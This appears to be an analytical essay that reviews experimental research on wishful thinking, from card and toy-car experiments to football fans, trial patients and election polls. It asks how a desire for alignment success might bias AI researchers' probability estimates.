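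Most of the studies used races between toy cars. In the first, 53 students were randomly assigned to a blue or yellow team and could win a snack if their team won enough races. They handled each pair of cars before predicting the winner, which gave them partial evidence. When the cars looked equally fast, the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time, and the blue team did so 43% of the time. When the yellow car looked clearly faster, the two groups hardly differed (85% and 83%).

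The researchers also varied the role of chance by running some races on smooth tracks and others on lanes full of posts and rough strips that threw cars off course. They expected more wishful predictions on the rough lanes, since a slow car might get lucky there, but found no reliable difference. Hanging a sign over the course that read "Opportunity Parkway" instead of "Hazard Parkway" didn't increase wishful predictions either.

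The last two studies left participants closer to pure ignorance about the outcome. Two robots in an online game each presented a grid of 400 coloured squares, and 256 participants had four seconds to look before predicting which robot would win. In one version, the robot with more squares of a given colour won, so participants could have worked out the answer if they had had time to count. They still predicted that a robot would win about 13 percentage points more often when it was their own. In the other version, only a randomly chosen eighth of each grid counted, and the gap was about 20 points.

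Across all the studies, desire had a large average effect on predictions, at 1.11 standard deviations (95% interval 0.74 to 1.48). The bias was greater when the evidence was more evenly balanced, with a difference of 0.35 (0.15 to 0.55). The amount of chance made no clear difference overall (0.12), although it did in the robot game. Windschitl and colleagues accept that these results limit the biased-guessing account, since people made wishful predictions even when chance played almost no part.

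These studies involve a kind of uncertainty comparable to that in alignment, but the published analysis focuses mostly on point predictions. A person who picks her own robot to win after a four-second glance may still believe it has a 45% chance of winning. We therefore can't infer from the large effect how far desire would move a researcher's stated probability.

### The sceptics' case

Some psychologists doubt that desire directly raises probability estimates. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, looked for the effect in seven experiments. In the first four, people saw a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one colour at random. Their estimates were no higher when drawing that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

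The next two experiments used stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made people favour one side did not make them think it more likely to win. A prize that depended on which side won had a slight effect on their estimates. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones stock index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who stood to gain from a large move did not think it more likely. However, the experimenters had also offered a prize for accuracy, and Krizan and Windschitl report that participants' comments suggested this prize might have suppressed a bias.

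Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire, where it has an effect, changes which evidence comes to mind, and that people judge an outcome's probability from a given body of evidence without regard to their wishes. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* has since challenged the second conclusion, reporting that people also gave more weight to desirable evidence.

In an experiment published in 2008, people estimated teams' chances in upcoming World Cup football matches after the experimenters promised them money if a randomly chosen team won. They gave that team a higher probability than people whose money depended on its opponent. In a follow-up, the experimenters drew attention to one team without offering any money, and people rated that team's chances higher too. The prize may therefore have raised estimates just by making people think about one team, rather than by making them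 want it to win.

Attention cannot explain the card predictions, however. Students predicted the losing card less often than a card with no payoff, even though a card that would cost them a dollar is presumably at least as noticeable. But the World Cup participants gave probabilities rather than predictions, so the sceptics' explanation may still be right for probabilities. If so, AI surveys that ask for the chance of success might produce higher estimates of success than surveys that ask for the chance of doom, even from people with the same wishes.

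*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) challenges a different and more famous body of evidence, the hundreds of surveys in which people have said they are less likely than the average person to suffer misfortunes such as heart disease. It shows that unbiased people could produce this result. Suppose that 6% of people will get lung cancer, and that everyone already knows whether they will. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 6% answer +3, and the other 94% answer a mild −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism, although every answer is reasonable.

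The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, but real optimism would make them overestimate their chances of those events too. In five studies that allowed for such artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chances of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

Their work undermines the claim that people are optimists by nature, a common reason for expecting wishful forecasts. It does not undermine the card, race and robot experiments, which compare randomly formed groups or the same people under different payoffs. It also does not show that desire has no effect on probability estimates, because the survey participants compared themselves with others and the researchers did not vary what participants wanted.

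### From small prizes to alignment

A researcher who says "I think we'll solve alignment" may be giving a hunch, which the experiments suggest her wishes could strongly affect. She might still put the chance at 30% if asked for a number. Park and colleagues mention a similar split among petroleum experts. Many predicted that an exploratory well would succeed even when they had put its chance of success below 30%. That study did not vary what the experts wanted, but it shows that professionals can predict an outcome they have rated unlikely. A confident statement from an AI laboratory is therefore weak evidence of the probabilities its staff would give.

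A stated probability of alignment success is probably less vulnerable, but the card games give only limited reassurance about it. Participants in those games could read the right answer off the deck. An alignment researcher has to build her estimate from papers, arguments and memories, so a wish could influence it at many more points. Even Bar-Hillel and Budescu's conclusion leaves room for this, because much of her work is deciding what evidence to consider.

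The closest figure in the meta-analysis is the small effect for realistic events, g = 0.20. Its size in percentage points depends on how much people's answers vary. If researchers' estimates of alignment success had a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect would be 5 points. Most of those experiments compared people who wanted an outcome with people who wanted its opposite, so the shift from a neutral person's estimate might be only half as large. The hopeful researcher's extra 15 points would be an effect of 0.6 on the same scale, three times the average. Effects that large appeared in the dart and dot experiments, but the average is based on five samples with inconsistent results.

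The stakes in these experiments were also much lower. Participants wanted a dollar, a snack or an easier task, whereas alignment researchers may believe that their children's lives depend on the outcome. A stronger wish might produce a stronger bias, and the hungry participants' confidence about the hamburger is weak evidence that it does. Higher stakes might also make people more careful, or frighten them into overestimating the danger. Windschitl and colleagues say only that more desirable outcomes might or might not change the amount of bias, and experiments with small prizes can't settle the question.

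A bias that nearly all alignment researchers shared would also be hard to notice. If wanting success added five percentage points to every researcher's estimate, they would disagree no more than before, and the average of their estimates would also rise by five points.

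## Does the bias survive months of feedback?

*Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) followed fans of the National Football League (NFL), the top American professional league, through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. The fans were as biased towards their own teams after four months as they had been after four weeks. Experience should have had a good chance of correcting their wishful forecasts, because they found out every week whether they were right, while the students in the card experiments saw no results until the last round was over. Fans also usually want a win much more than the students wanted a dollar.

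### A season of predictions

The researchers analysed the answers of 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys. Another 342 completed fewer. They resembled the others in most ways but followed the sport a little less closely. Each week the fans predicted the winner and the margin of victory in every game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. The week's best forecaster also won $50, and the researchers posted everyone's earnings on a website.

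Football predictions can also be compared with the point spread, the margin by which professional bookmakers expect one team to beat the other. Earlier research had found point spreads to be unbiased, so they show what a well-informed person with no favourite would expect.

Fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time and other teams about half the time. On average, the favourite teams won exactly half their games. In every week of the season, at least 60% of fans picked their favourite team. The bias shrank a little in the early weeks and then grew again.

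Over the season, the fans did get better at telling which games their favourite team would win, but they still predicted too many wins. Massey and colleagues distinguish bias from discrimination, which is how well predictions separate one case from another. They give the example of two weather forecasters in a city where the temperature averages 50°F. One forecasts 50°F every day, so she has no bias but can't tell a warm day from a cold one. The other can tell them apart, but his forecasts average 60°F. The fans became more like the second forecaster. They did not improve at predicting games between other teams, presumably because they paid less attention to those games. Their predicted margins also became no more accurate.

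A fan might easily have missed the bias in her own record. Each team played about 15 of the games in the study, so a typical fan predicted about ten wins and saw seven or eight. Chance alone typically moves the number of wins by about two, so she could reasonably have blamed bad luck, even though the pattern was clear across 386 people.

### Did wanting a win cause the bias?

These fans chose their own teams, so something other than desire might explain their predictions. Massey and colleagues tested the role of desire in four ways.

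| What the test compared | Result |
|---|---|
| A fan's favourite team with all other teams | Fans were 18.8 percentage points more likely to pick their favourite, or 16.4 points with controls |
| Teams that a fan liked more or less before the season | +4.2 points for each standard deviation of liking |
| Weeks when a fan wanted her favourite to win more or less | +5.0 points for each standard deviation of desire |
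| Close games with one-sided games | The bias towards favourites was largest in close games |

The researchers controlled for the point spread, the actual result, the team's record, and its chance of reaching the championship game, which they inferred from ticket prices. They also controlled for how much the fan knew about the team and how much of its previous game she had watched. These controls hardly reduced the bias, so it did not arise mainly because people support good teams or know more about their own. The fans' teams also did not win more than half their games, as they would have if the fans had good private reasons for confidence.

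The weekly ratings are especially useful because they compare each fan with herself, which rules out her temperament and her history with the team as explanations. However, fans gave these ratings after making their predictions. A fan who had just predicted a win might have said she wanted it more, perhaps because she now had money at stake.

The fourth test is weaker. Massey and colleagues reason that desire influences a judgment more when the evidence is ambiguous, so a peak in close games supports their explanation. But desire would change the most picks in close games even if it raised every estimate by the same amount. If a fan's team has a 20% chance of winning and her desire raises her estimate to 25%, she will still pick the opponent. If the team has a 48% chance, the same five-point increase will change her pick.

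### From picks to probabilities

The main results are the shares of fans who picked their team to win. When the point spread implied that a team had a 30% chance of winning, about half its fans picked it. At 50%, about 70% of them did, and at 70%, about 90% did. These shares aren't the probabilities that fans gave their team, since 70% of fans can pick a team without any of them believing that it has a 70% chance. Massey and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as if fans saw unlikely wins as even bets.

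A 20-point bias in fans' picks could come from a shift of only five or ten points in their credences. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of winning, and its fans' credences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each fan picks the team if her credence is above 50%. If the average credence is 50%, half of them will pick the team. For 70% to pick it, the average has to rise only to about 55%, or to about 60% if the standard deviation is 20 points. Either shift is smaller than the 15 points that separate the hopeful alignment researcher from her colleague.

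The researchers found the same bias in the predicted margins, which are graded answers. But a fan who picked her team to win also had to predict a positive margin, so the margins partly repeat her pick.

### More wins than games

Love, Kopeć and Guest, in *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, found a way to detect bias without bookmakers' odds. Each of the NFL's 32 teams played 16 games in a season, and every win for one team was a loss for another. Ignoring ties, the teams therefore had to win 256 games in total, an average of eight each. If each team's supporters forecast its wins and the forecasts add up to more than 256, they can't all be right.

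Before the 2015 season, 1,116 fans predicted how many games their favourite and least favourite teams would win. The researchers averaged the answers for each team first, so that popular, successful teams would not count for more. Fans predicted an average of 9.59 wins for their favourite teams and 6.10 for their least favourite. Across the league, the supporters' forecasts add up to about 307 wins, or 51 more than were possible.

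Ignorance doesn't explain the excess, since fans who could answer a question about the rules predicted even more wins for their favourites, 10.30 on average. Attention alone also wouldn't make people underestimate a team they hate, since they probably think about that team a lot.

Sports reporters also overestimated how many games their teams would win, though by less than fans did. Before the 2014 season, 32 ESPN reporters each forecast the record of the team they covered. Their forecasts averaged 8.93 wins, or about 30 more wins in total than the season's games allowed. Reporters may be a better comparison for alignment researchers than fans are, because their job is to analyse the subject. But Love and colleagues did not measure whether the reporters wanted their teams to win. A reporter who spends all summer hearing about one team's new players, and little about other teams', could become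 too optimistic without caring who wins.

Love and colleagues suggest that fans stay optimistic from year to year partly because weak teams usually improve. In the ten previous seasons, a team that won only four games had a 79% chance of doing better the next year. Its fans were right to expect improvement, but they overestimated it. Past results imply that such a team will win 6.7 games the next season, while the trend in supporters' forecasts implies 7.7. People who disliked the team expected about 4.2.

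The zero-sum test shows that a group is biased but cannot identify which members are. It also doesn't apply directly to alignment, because success would be good for nearly everyone and no opposing side has supporters whose forecasts could be added to the total. It could work for narrower questions with only one winner. If the staff of five laboratories each gave their own laboratory a 40% chance of being first to solve a technical problem, their probabilities would add up to 200%.

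### Do fans believe their predictions?

Neither study rules out that some fans predicted a win out of loyalty while privately expecting a defeat. Love and colleagues paid participants 25 cents each and mentioned no reward for accuracy. Massey and colleagues paid for accuracy but averaged the errors over the week's games, so a fan who changed one prediction from a two-point loss to a two-point win would have given up at most about seven cents of her weekly pay.

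Massey and colleagues doubt that loyalty explains their results, because it would have to extend to teams a fan merely likes, vary from week to week with how much she wants a win, and disappear when a game is one-sided. The last seems quite natural, since backing your team hardly makes you look foolish unless the game is one-sided. The other two are harder to explain by loyalty.

In *Is Optimism Real?*, two of the same researchers, Simmons and Massey (2012), tested whether a larger reward for accuracy would reduce the bias. They asked 770 fans to predict a single game from the 2010 season and promised each a gift certificate, worth either $5 or $50, for a correct prediction. Partisans predicted a game involving their favourite team, and neutrals predicted a game involving neither their favourite nor their least favourite team. With $5 at stake, 81.0% of the partisans picked their own team,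 and with $50 at stake, 75.7% did. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Many of these partisans were right to pick their team, because bookmakers also expected it to win. In a comparison with neutrals, which allows for this, supporting a team multiplied the odds of picking it by about 4.8 overall, and by about 4.1 when $50 was at stake. The totals also imply that at least 97 of the 185 partisans of weaker teams picked their own side, even if all 222 partisans of stronger teams did.

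After predicting a winner, the fans estimated the probability that it would win. Fans of weaker teams gave an average of about 70%, counting both those who picked their own team and those who picked its opponent. If the two groups were equally confident, fans of weaker teams gave their own teams about a 51% chance on average, although bookmakers expected all of those teams to lose. This suggests that the bias affected stated probabilities too. But the fans had already picked a winner, and they may have chosen a probability to match.

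Simmons and Massey also analyzed 313 "true believers" separately. These fans gave their predicted winner more than a 50% chance, said they would be more surprised if it lost than if it won, described themselves as extremely motivated to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed their prediction. Among them, supporting a team still multiplied the odds of picking it by about 3.3.

This check has a flaw, because leaving out insincere fans can make an unbiased group look biased. Suppose 30 of a weaker team's 100 supporters think it will win, the same share as among neutrals, and another 20 pick it out of loyalty but admit they don't believe it. Without those 20, the share who pick their team is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, although nobody's belief is biased. This effect is probably too small to explain the result. Leaving out a fifth of the supporters in the example raises the odds that a supporter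 picks the team by a factor of 1.4. About a fifth of the weaker teams' actual supporters did not claim to believe their prediction, but the factor among those who did was 3.9.

Loyalty could still explain some of the picks. A fan who privately gives her team a 40% chance gives up $10 on average by picking it for a $50 prize, and some fans might accept that loss. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016), more than 45% of college sports fans in two studies turned down a free $5 bet against their own team. The researchers attributed the refusals to the fans' sense of identity, not to optimism, and found that larger rewards made people more willing to bet against their side. Simmons and Massey accept that a prize of $500 or $5,000 might have reduced the bias further, and that a small share of their participants probably did not fully believe their predictions.

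Continuing to raise the prize would not show whether fans' predictions are sincere either. As Massey and colleagues had pointed out, a fan offered a very large prize might bet against her team so that a defeat would at least bring her some money. Her prediction would then make her look less hopeful than she was. The follow-up questions don't have this problem, but a fan loyal enough to misstate her prediction might also misstate how sincere it was.

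### Changing the question instead of the reward

Cancer patients in early trials of new treatments often estimate a much higher chance of benefiting than past trials suggest. They want the treatment to work at least as much as any fan wants their team to win. Their estimates also depend heavily on the question they are asked.

In *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 171 patients into three groups. All had joined a trial but not yet received the treatment. The first group said how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that the therapy would control their cancer. The second said how many of 100 people in the study could expect the therapy to control theirs. The third answered the confidence question, discussed it with the interviewer, and then answered the question about 100 people (wording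 from the ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials*).

Answers averaged 64.4 on the confidence question and 43.1 on the question about 100 people. The third group averaged 51.6 on the latter question. The researchers had expected the discussion to lower that average, but if anything it was higher than the second group's.

An individual patient might have good reasons to expect a better result than most, such as being younger or fitter, but patients cannot on average do better than the group's average. Because patients were randomly assigned one of the two questions, the average answers should have been about equal if everyone had answered with a forecast. The 21-point gap therefore reflects either a difference in what patients believed about themselves and about others, or something other than belief.

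Weinfurt and colleagues suggest that the confidence question lets patients express optimism. Patients who scored higher on a trait optimism questionnaire gave somewhat higher answers to that question (a correlation of 0.20), but not to the question about 100 people. Interviews support this reading. In *The culture of faith and hope*, Sulmasy, Astrow and colleagues (2010) asked 45 trial patients to justify their expectations. Many knew that few patients would benefit but still gave themselves a good chance, often explaining that positive thoughts and words improve the odds. According to Duke Health's *Patients' High Expectations of Benefit in Early Stage Clinical Trials*, only 16% of the patients in an earlier study by Weinfurt's team had based their answers on what clinicians or the consent process had told them.

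Still, a patient may believe the number she gives if she thinks saying it makes it more likely to come true. Even the lower average, 43 in 100, was higher than past trials would justify. Patients in that group may also have been expressing optimism, or they may have misunderstood what they had been told. In both groups, those who knew less about the research tended to give higher answers. The study varied only the wording, not how much patients wanted to recover, so it can't show how much of the excess came from desire.

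Hopeful answers can matter even when people know the official figure. In *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 399 women to imagine that their baby would be born extremely early, and showed them a survival rate of either 15 or 45 in 100. The women's gut feelings about their own baby's chances were too optimistic, even when they had first converted the rate into a percentage for that baby. These feelings predicted which treatment they chose, but the rate they had seen did not. The scenario was imaginary, but the result is a reason to take hopeful answers seriously.

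### Alignment has no weekly results and no bookmaker

Like the football fans, alignment researchers want one outcome strongly for years. Massey and colleagues call football in many ways a best case for learning from experience, because the feedback is frequent, precise and objective. An alignment researcher also gets feedback, for example when a training method fails on a new model, but people can disagree about what each result implies for much more powerful systems. If wanting success has inflated her estimate, she is less likely than a fan to discover it. The football results do not show that her estimate is inflated, and she may have more reason than a fan to be careful, since a wrong forecast could have much worse consequences for her than the seven cents at stake for a fan.

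Nobody can look up the right answer for her either. Massey and colleagues used the results of 7,406 NFL games played since 1978 to turn point spreads into probabilities. Bookmakers' figures deserve trust because they have been checked against so many results. A market could put a price on alignment success, but nobody could check whether such prices tend to be right, because nobody has yet built extremely powerful AI, aligned or not. Neutral forecasters are also scarce, because almost everyone wants to survive and so hopes alignment succeeds.

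Another difference between fans and alignment researchers is that fans cannot affect the game. *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future* (Barnfield and Johns, 2025) suggests that wishful election forecasts may come from voters' sense that they can influence the result. If so, alignment researchers could be more prone to the bias than fans are. People can stay overconfident for a long time about things they influence. *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) found that truckers kept overpredicting their own weekly productivity over two years, and *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) found similar overconfidence among managers who repeatedly learned how they had ranked in a workplace tournament. But these people were judging their own performance, which involves pride as well as hope.

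The problem of loyalty also applies to alignment researchers. If a journalist asks a researcher how confident she is that alignment will succeed, she may answer as the patients did, to show commitment or to encourage her colleagues. If she says 45% but believes 30%, she will mislead a funder just as badly as if hope had changed her mind. But unlike someone who believes the 45%, she can still use the correct figure when she decides what to work on.

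## How could a desire change an estimate?

Football fans and patients in cancer trials gave answers that leaned towards what they wanted, but the answers alone don't show how the desire affected them. An alignment researcher starts with some view of the odds, looks for evidence, decides how much each finding counts, then stops looking and settles on a probability. Her wish for success could affect any of these steps. Russo and Corbin (*Not by desire alone*, 2016) count nine possible mechanisms in Krizan and Windschitl's review, several of which concern how people search for information or evaluate it.

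### From the first guess to the last piece of evidence

Desire may raise the starting estimate, as when someone who wants a fine day expects one before looking outside. Strong evidence makes this error less important. Suppose the hopeful researcher starts at 45% and her colleague at 30%, and both then read results that are 20 times as likely if alignment will fail as if it will succeed. Their estimates fall to about 4% and 2%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 2, though it stays the same in log odds.

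A desire could affect the search for evidence. Wanting an outcome may bring favourable facts to mind first, and picturing it vividly, which Bovens considers part of hoping, could have the same effect. People also choose what to read, and *Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports that people who sought pleasant information formed more positive beliefs, and held them more confidently than beliefs based on less biased information.

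Desire may also affect how much weight someone gives each finding. Suppose the researcher from the earlier example again gets five encouraging and five discouraging results in a year, each of which should change the odds by a factor of 1.2. This time she reads all ten, but treats each encouraging one as if it multiplied the odds by 1.3. She ends the year at 39% instead of 30%. The error grows as she reads more, and a second year of equally mixed results takes her to 49%.

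Finally, people may stop looking for evidence sooner when they like what they have found. Patients are less likely to ask for a second opinion after good news than after bad news, although a dire diagnosis may also be more worth checking because it is rarer.

A researcher who requires less evidence for welcome conclusions can make overly optimistic predictions even when her probabilities are unbiased. Suppose she gives a new training method a 50% chance of working and runs a long series of small tests. If she stops testing and predicts success when her credence reaches 90%, or failure when it falls to 10%, she will predict success half the time. If she is eager for good news, she might predict success at 70% but still wait for 10% before predicting failure. She will then predict success two-thirds of the time. Yet as long as she reads each test correctly, 70% of the methods she rates at 70%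 will work, and her final credences will still average 50%. Similarly, prizes in the card experiments changed participants' predictions far more than their probabilities.

### The factory game

In the 2019 experiment in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt. In each round, they judged whether they were in a telephone factory, which made mostly telephones, or a television factory, which made mostly televisions. They could answer whenever they decided they had seen enough. They gained points for a correct judgment and lost points for a wrong one.

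The experimenters also told each participant that she had invested in one type of factory. She gained points whenever she was in that type and lost points whenever she was in the other, regardless of her answer. She therefore had a reason to want one answer to be true, but no reason to give that answer unless the evidence supported it.

Participants mistook 31% of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, and 25% of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. They also watched fewer items before reaching the welcome conclusion, and a smaller share of those items supported it.

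To find which steps were responsible, the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, which represents a person's leaning as a point moving between two boundaries, one for each answer. Evidence pushes the point along, with some random variation, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. Desire could move the starting point closer to the boundary for the desired answer, or make the point drift towards it faster. A shifted start mainly causes hasty mistakes, which people can correct by watching for longer, whereas a faster drift keeps adding to the error as they watch.

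The best-fitting version included both effects. The estimated starting point was 51.2% of the way to the welcome boundary, instead of halfway, and 62% of participants leaned in that direction. The effect on drift appeared in 87% of participants. A second study with 92 people gave the same pattern.

The researchers conclude that people gave desirable evidence more weight. But their best-fitting equation adds a fixed push towards the desired answer, regardless of how strong the evidence is. It fit better than an equation in which desirability multiplied the strength of the evidence. Desire may therefore have biased people towards the answer they wanted without making them give desirable evidence more weight.

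*The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (Strueder, Park and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different task. The researchers asked 147 people to predict the colour of a square drawn at random from a two-coloured grid, and made some colours more desirable than others. Participants needed less evidence to predict a colour they wanted, and more readily interpreted the evidence as supporting it.

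These results count against the idea that wishful predictions are only guesses made when the evidence runs out. But participants in both experiments chose between two answers rather than stating probabilities, and the researchers inferred the separate steps from a fitted model. Of these findings, the faster drift should worry alignment researchers most, because they follow the evidence for years.

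### Wanting an outcome and already expecting it

People often expect what they want, which makes it hard to tell why they resist bad news. A researcher who dismisses a discouraging paper may do so because she wants alignment to succeed. She may also do so because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, which could affect her even if she had no stake in the answer.

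*The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) reports a study that separated the effect of desire from that of prior belief. It was run before the 2016 US presidential election, when many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win. A poll showing Trump ahead would have contradicted what those supporters expected but matched what they wanted.

The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 811. About half expected their preferred candidate to win. Of the rest, 314 wanted Trump to win but expected Clinton to, and 91 wanted Clinton to win but expected Trump to. Everyone marked their expectation on a slider running from one candidate to the other. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a passage and a bar graph about national polls, which suggested that either Trump or Clinton was likely to win, and asked them to mark the slider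 again.

People moved further towards the polling evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with their first forecast. Contrary to the expected confirmation bias, they also moved further when the evidence contradicted their forecast, probably because many had started close to one end of the slider and had little room to become more confident. Among the 370 less confident people, the median move was 3.1 points out of 100 after welcome evidence and 0.7 after unwelcome evidence. Whether the evidence agreed with their forecast made little difference (1.8 points if it did and 2.0 if it did not).

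A difference of about two points is small, but it came from one short passage, and a campaign supplies hundreds. The researchers randomly assigned the polls but not the participants' wishes, a weakness that the card experiments avoid. People who hoped for one candidate and expected the other might have held their forecasts less firmly, though the main analysis adjusted for their initial confidence. They might also have had different views of polling. A Trump supporter who thought that pollsters were missing Trump's voters had a reason to discount a poll showing Clinton ahead, whether he thought so because of wishful thinking or because of something he knew.

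If desire acts independently of prior belief, it can distort a pessimist's estimates too. A researcher who gives alignment a 10% chance of success but badly wants to be wrong could overreact to an encouraging result, just as a more optimistic colleague might.

### Do people learn more from good news?

A larger and more disputed body of research concerns people's own risks. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked 32 people about 80 misfortunes, such as burglary. Participants estimated their own chance and the average person's chance of suffering each one, then saw the actual rate for people like them. They estimated both chances again in a second session straight afterwards. Their estimates of their own risk moved more when the news was good than when it was bad.

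Critics object that an unbiased person can produce this result for statistical reasons. One problem is deciding which news is good. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average risk of some disease is 20% and puts her own at 10%. She then learns that the average is 15%. In many studies, this would count as bad news because 15% is higher than her estimate for herself. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so she sensibly lowers her own estimate to 7.5%, and the researchers record her as moving the wrong way after bad news.

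Garrett and Sharot addressed this problem by also sorting the news by whether the actual rate was better or worse than the participant's estimate of the average. Participants still changed their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad news.

Even with the new sorting, people who reason perfectly can change their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Imagine two people who both correctly believe that their own odds of a misfortune are half the average person's. One thinks the average risk is 40%, the other thinks it is 20%, and both learn that it is 30%. Each has misjudged the average by 10 points. The first should lower her estimate of her own risk from 25.0% to 17.6%, a change of 7.4 points, and the second should raise hers from 11.1% to 17.6%, a change of 6.5 points. The example is relevant to Garrett and Sharot's participants, 84% of whom, on average,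 rated their own risk as lower than other people's. They adjusted for people's first estimates and for the size of their errors, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. The difference in this example is also less than one point, too small to explain a large asymmetry by itself.

The result for the average person's risk is more relevant to alignment, since whether alignment succeeds is a fact about the world, not about one person's health or habits. At first, people's estimates of the average risk also seemed to move more after good news than after bad. When the researchers sorted the news by these estimates and made their statistical adjustments, the difference was no longer significant. Much of the difference arose because people had overestimated more risks than they had underestimated, so they received more good news than bad.

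The study had 32 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest bias in beliefs about general facts. Tappin and colleagues did find such a bias in beliefs about an election. The sample was also selective. Garrett and Sharot excluded six people whose questionnaire scores suggested depression, because earlier studies had found no good-news bias in depressed people.

### An early favourite and the pull of consistency

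Russo and Corbin propose that desire affects belief indirectly, because people like their beliefs and preferences to agree. A baseball fan who wants her team to win but expects it to lose can reduce the conflict by changing either attitude. Her forecast is easier to change because it depends on today's pitchers and where the teams are playing, while her loyalty may go back to childhood. When the preference is weaker, it may change instead.

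To test the idea, the researchers asked 708 baseball fans about eight games, one of which involved their favourite team. For each game, the fans saw the facts a newspaper would print. Some said which team they wanted to win before predicting the winner, and others made the prediction first. The researchers measured bias by comparing the fans' probabilities with the average probability from four statistical models.

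The intervention came after the fourth game. One group spent three minutes on a puzzle about why most people now reject the prejudices of a century ago, if people then were basically no different from people today. This was meant to strengthen their desire for consistency. The other group got an easier version without the contradiction. Everybody then read about the evolution of the horse for three minutes, because delaying progress towards a goal is thought to strengthen the goal.

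The puzzle increased fans' bias towards their own team if they stated their preference first, but reduced it if they made their prediction first, bringing their forecasts closer to the facts they had just read. If the account is right, a desire for consistency can make a forecast more wishful or more accurate, depending on what the person is trying to be consistent with. But only 165 fans were asked about their favourite team's game after the difficult puzzle, and they were split between the two question orders, so each effect was measured on fewer than 90 people.

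A desire for consistency could also turn a slight early preference into a lasting error. *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice* describes how people who tentatively prefer one option evaluate later information in its favour. Researchers have found this distortion among auditors, physicians and entrepreneurs as well as students. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) contrasts it with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, in which the strength of new evidence does not depend on which answer is currently ahead. Russo reports that showing people all the evidence at once partly reduces the distortion.

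Suppose that wanting a safety technique to work makes a researcher favour it slightly after one experiment. If she then reads the second experiment generously because she already favours the technique, and the third more generously still, further evidence will no longer correct her initial bias. If the first experiment fails, consistency should work against her wishes and lead her to read the later ones too harshly. Tappin and colleagues' results do not fit this prediction well, since desire affected people's updating even when it conflicted with their forecast. Consistency may add to the effect of desire, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

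Some researchers deny that wishful thinking requires faulty updating. *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible* argues that setting a goal gives people private information in the form of feelings, and that these feelings systematically support conclusions that suit the goal. Two groups with the same prior beliefs could then see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, even though both update correctly. How much this excuses a researcher depends on where her feelings come from. Her sense that the work is going well may reflect many small observations that she could not list, but if she would have felt it about any project she had adopted, it is weak evidence about this one.

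### A trade-off between comfort and accuracy

Economists have a simpler model of wishful thinking that leaves out the separate steps. They assume that people enjoy expecting good things but incur a penalty for departing from the evidence. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) model people who get utility from their beliefs and therefore interpret information optimistically. According to Burgh and Melo (2024), that model bases the penalty on relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Their paper, *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, extends the approach to a wide range of possible penalties.

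Let p be the probability of success that the evidence supports, and q the credence the person adopts. Let S be the value she places on success and F the value she places on failure. She adopts the q that maximises

qS + (1 − q)F − (1/θ) × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first two terms give the expected value of the future as she sees it. The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The number 1/θ sets the price of distortion, so a high θ means that wishful thinking is cheap. At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference to the total, which requires

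S − F = (1/θ) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

Multiplying by θ and rearranging gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + θ(S − F)

Desire therefore adds a constant, θ(S − F), to the log odds. With more than two outcomes, the same calculation gives each outcome a q proportional to p × exp(θu), where u is the outcome's value. People need not do this calculation consciously for the model to apply.

Suppose that desire multiplies the odds by 7/3, a shift of 0.85 in log odds. That turns 50% into 70%, which is also the share of NFL fans who picked their own team when bookmakers gave it an even chance. The table compares this with two other penalties that Burgh and Melo analyse, each set so that 50% again becomes 70%. The chi-squared penalty depends on the square of the distortion. The threshold penalty, from *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025), lets people multiply an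 outcome's probability by anything up to a fixed limit (here 1.4) without penalty, but never by more.

| Evidence supports | Relative entropy | Chi-squared | Threshold | Fans who picked their team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 17% | 14% | – |
| 30% | 50% | 47% | 42% | about 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | about 70% |
| 70% | 84% | 87% | 98% | about 90% |

The constant shift in log odds follows from using relative entropy as the penalty, and other reasonable penalties do not produce it. The football figures are shares of fans, not credences, so they cannot show which penalty is right. None of these numbers measures how much desire changes anyone's forecast about AI.

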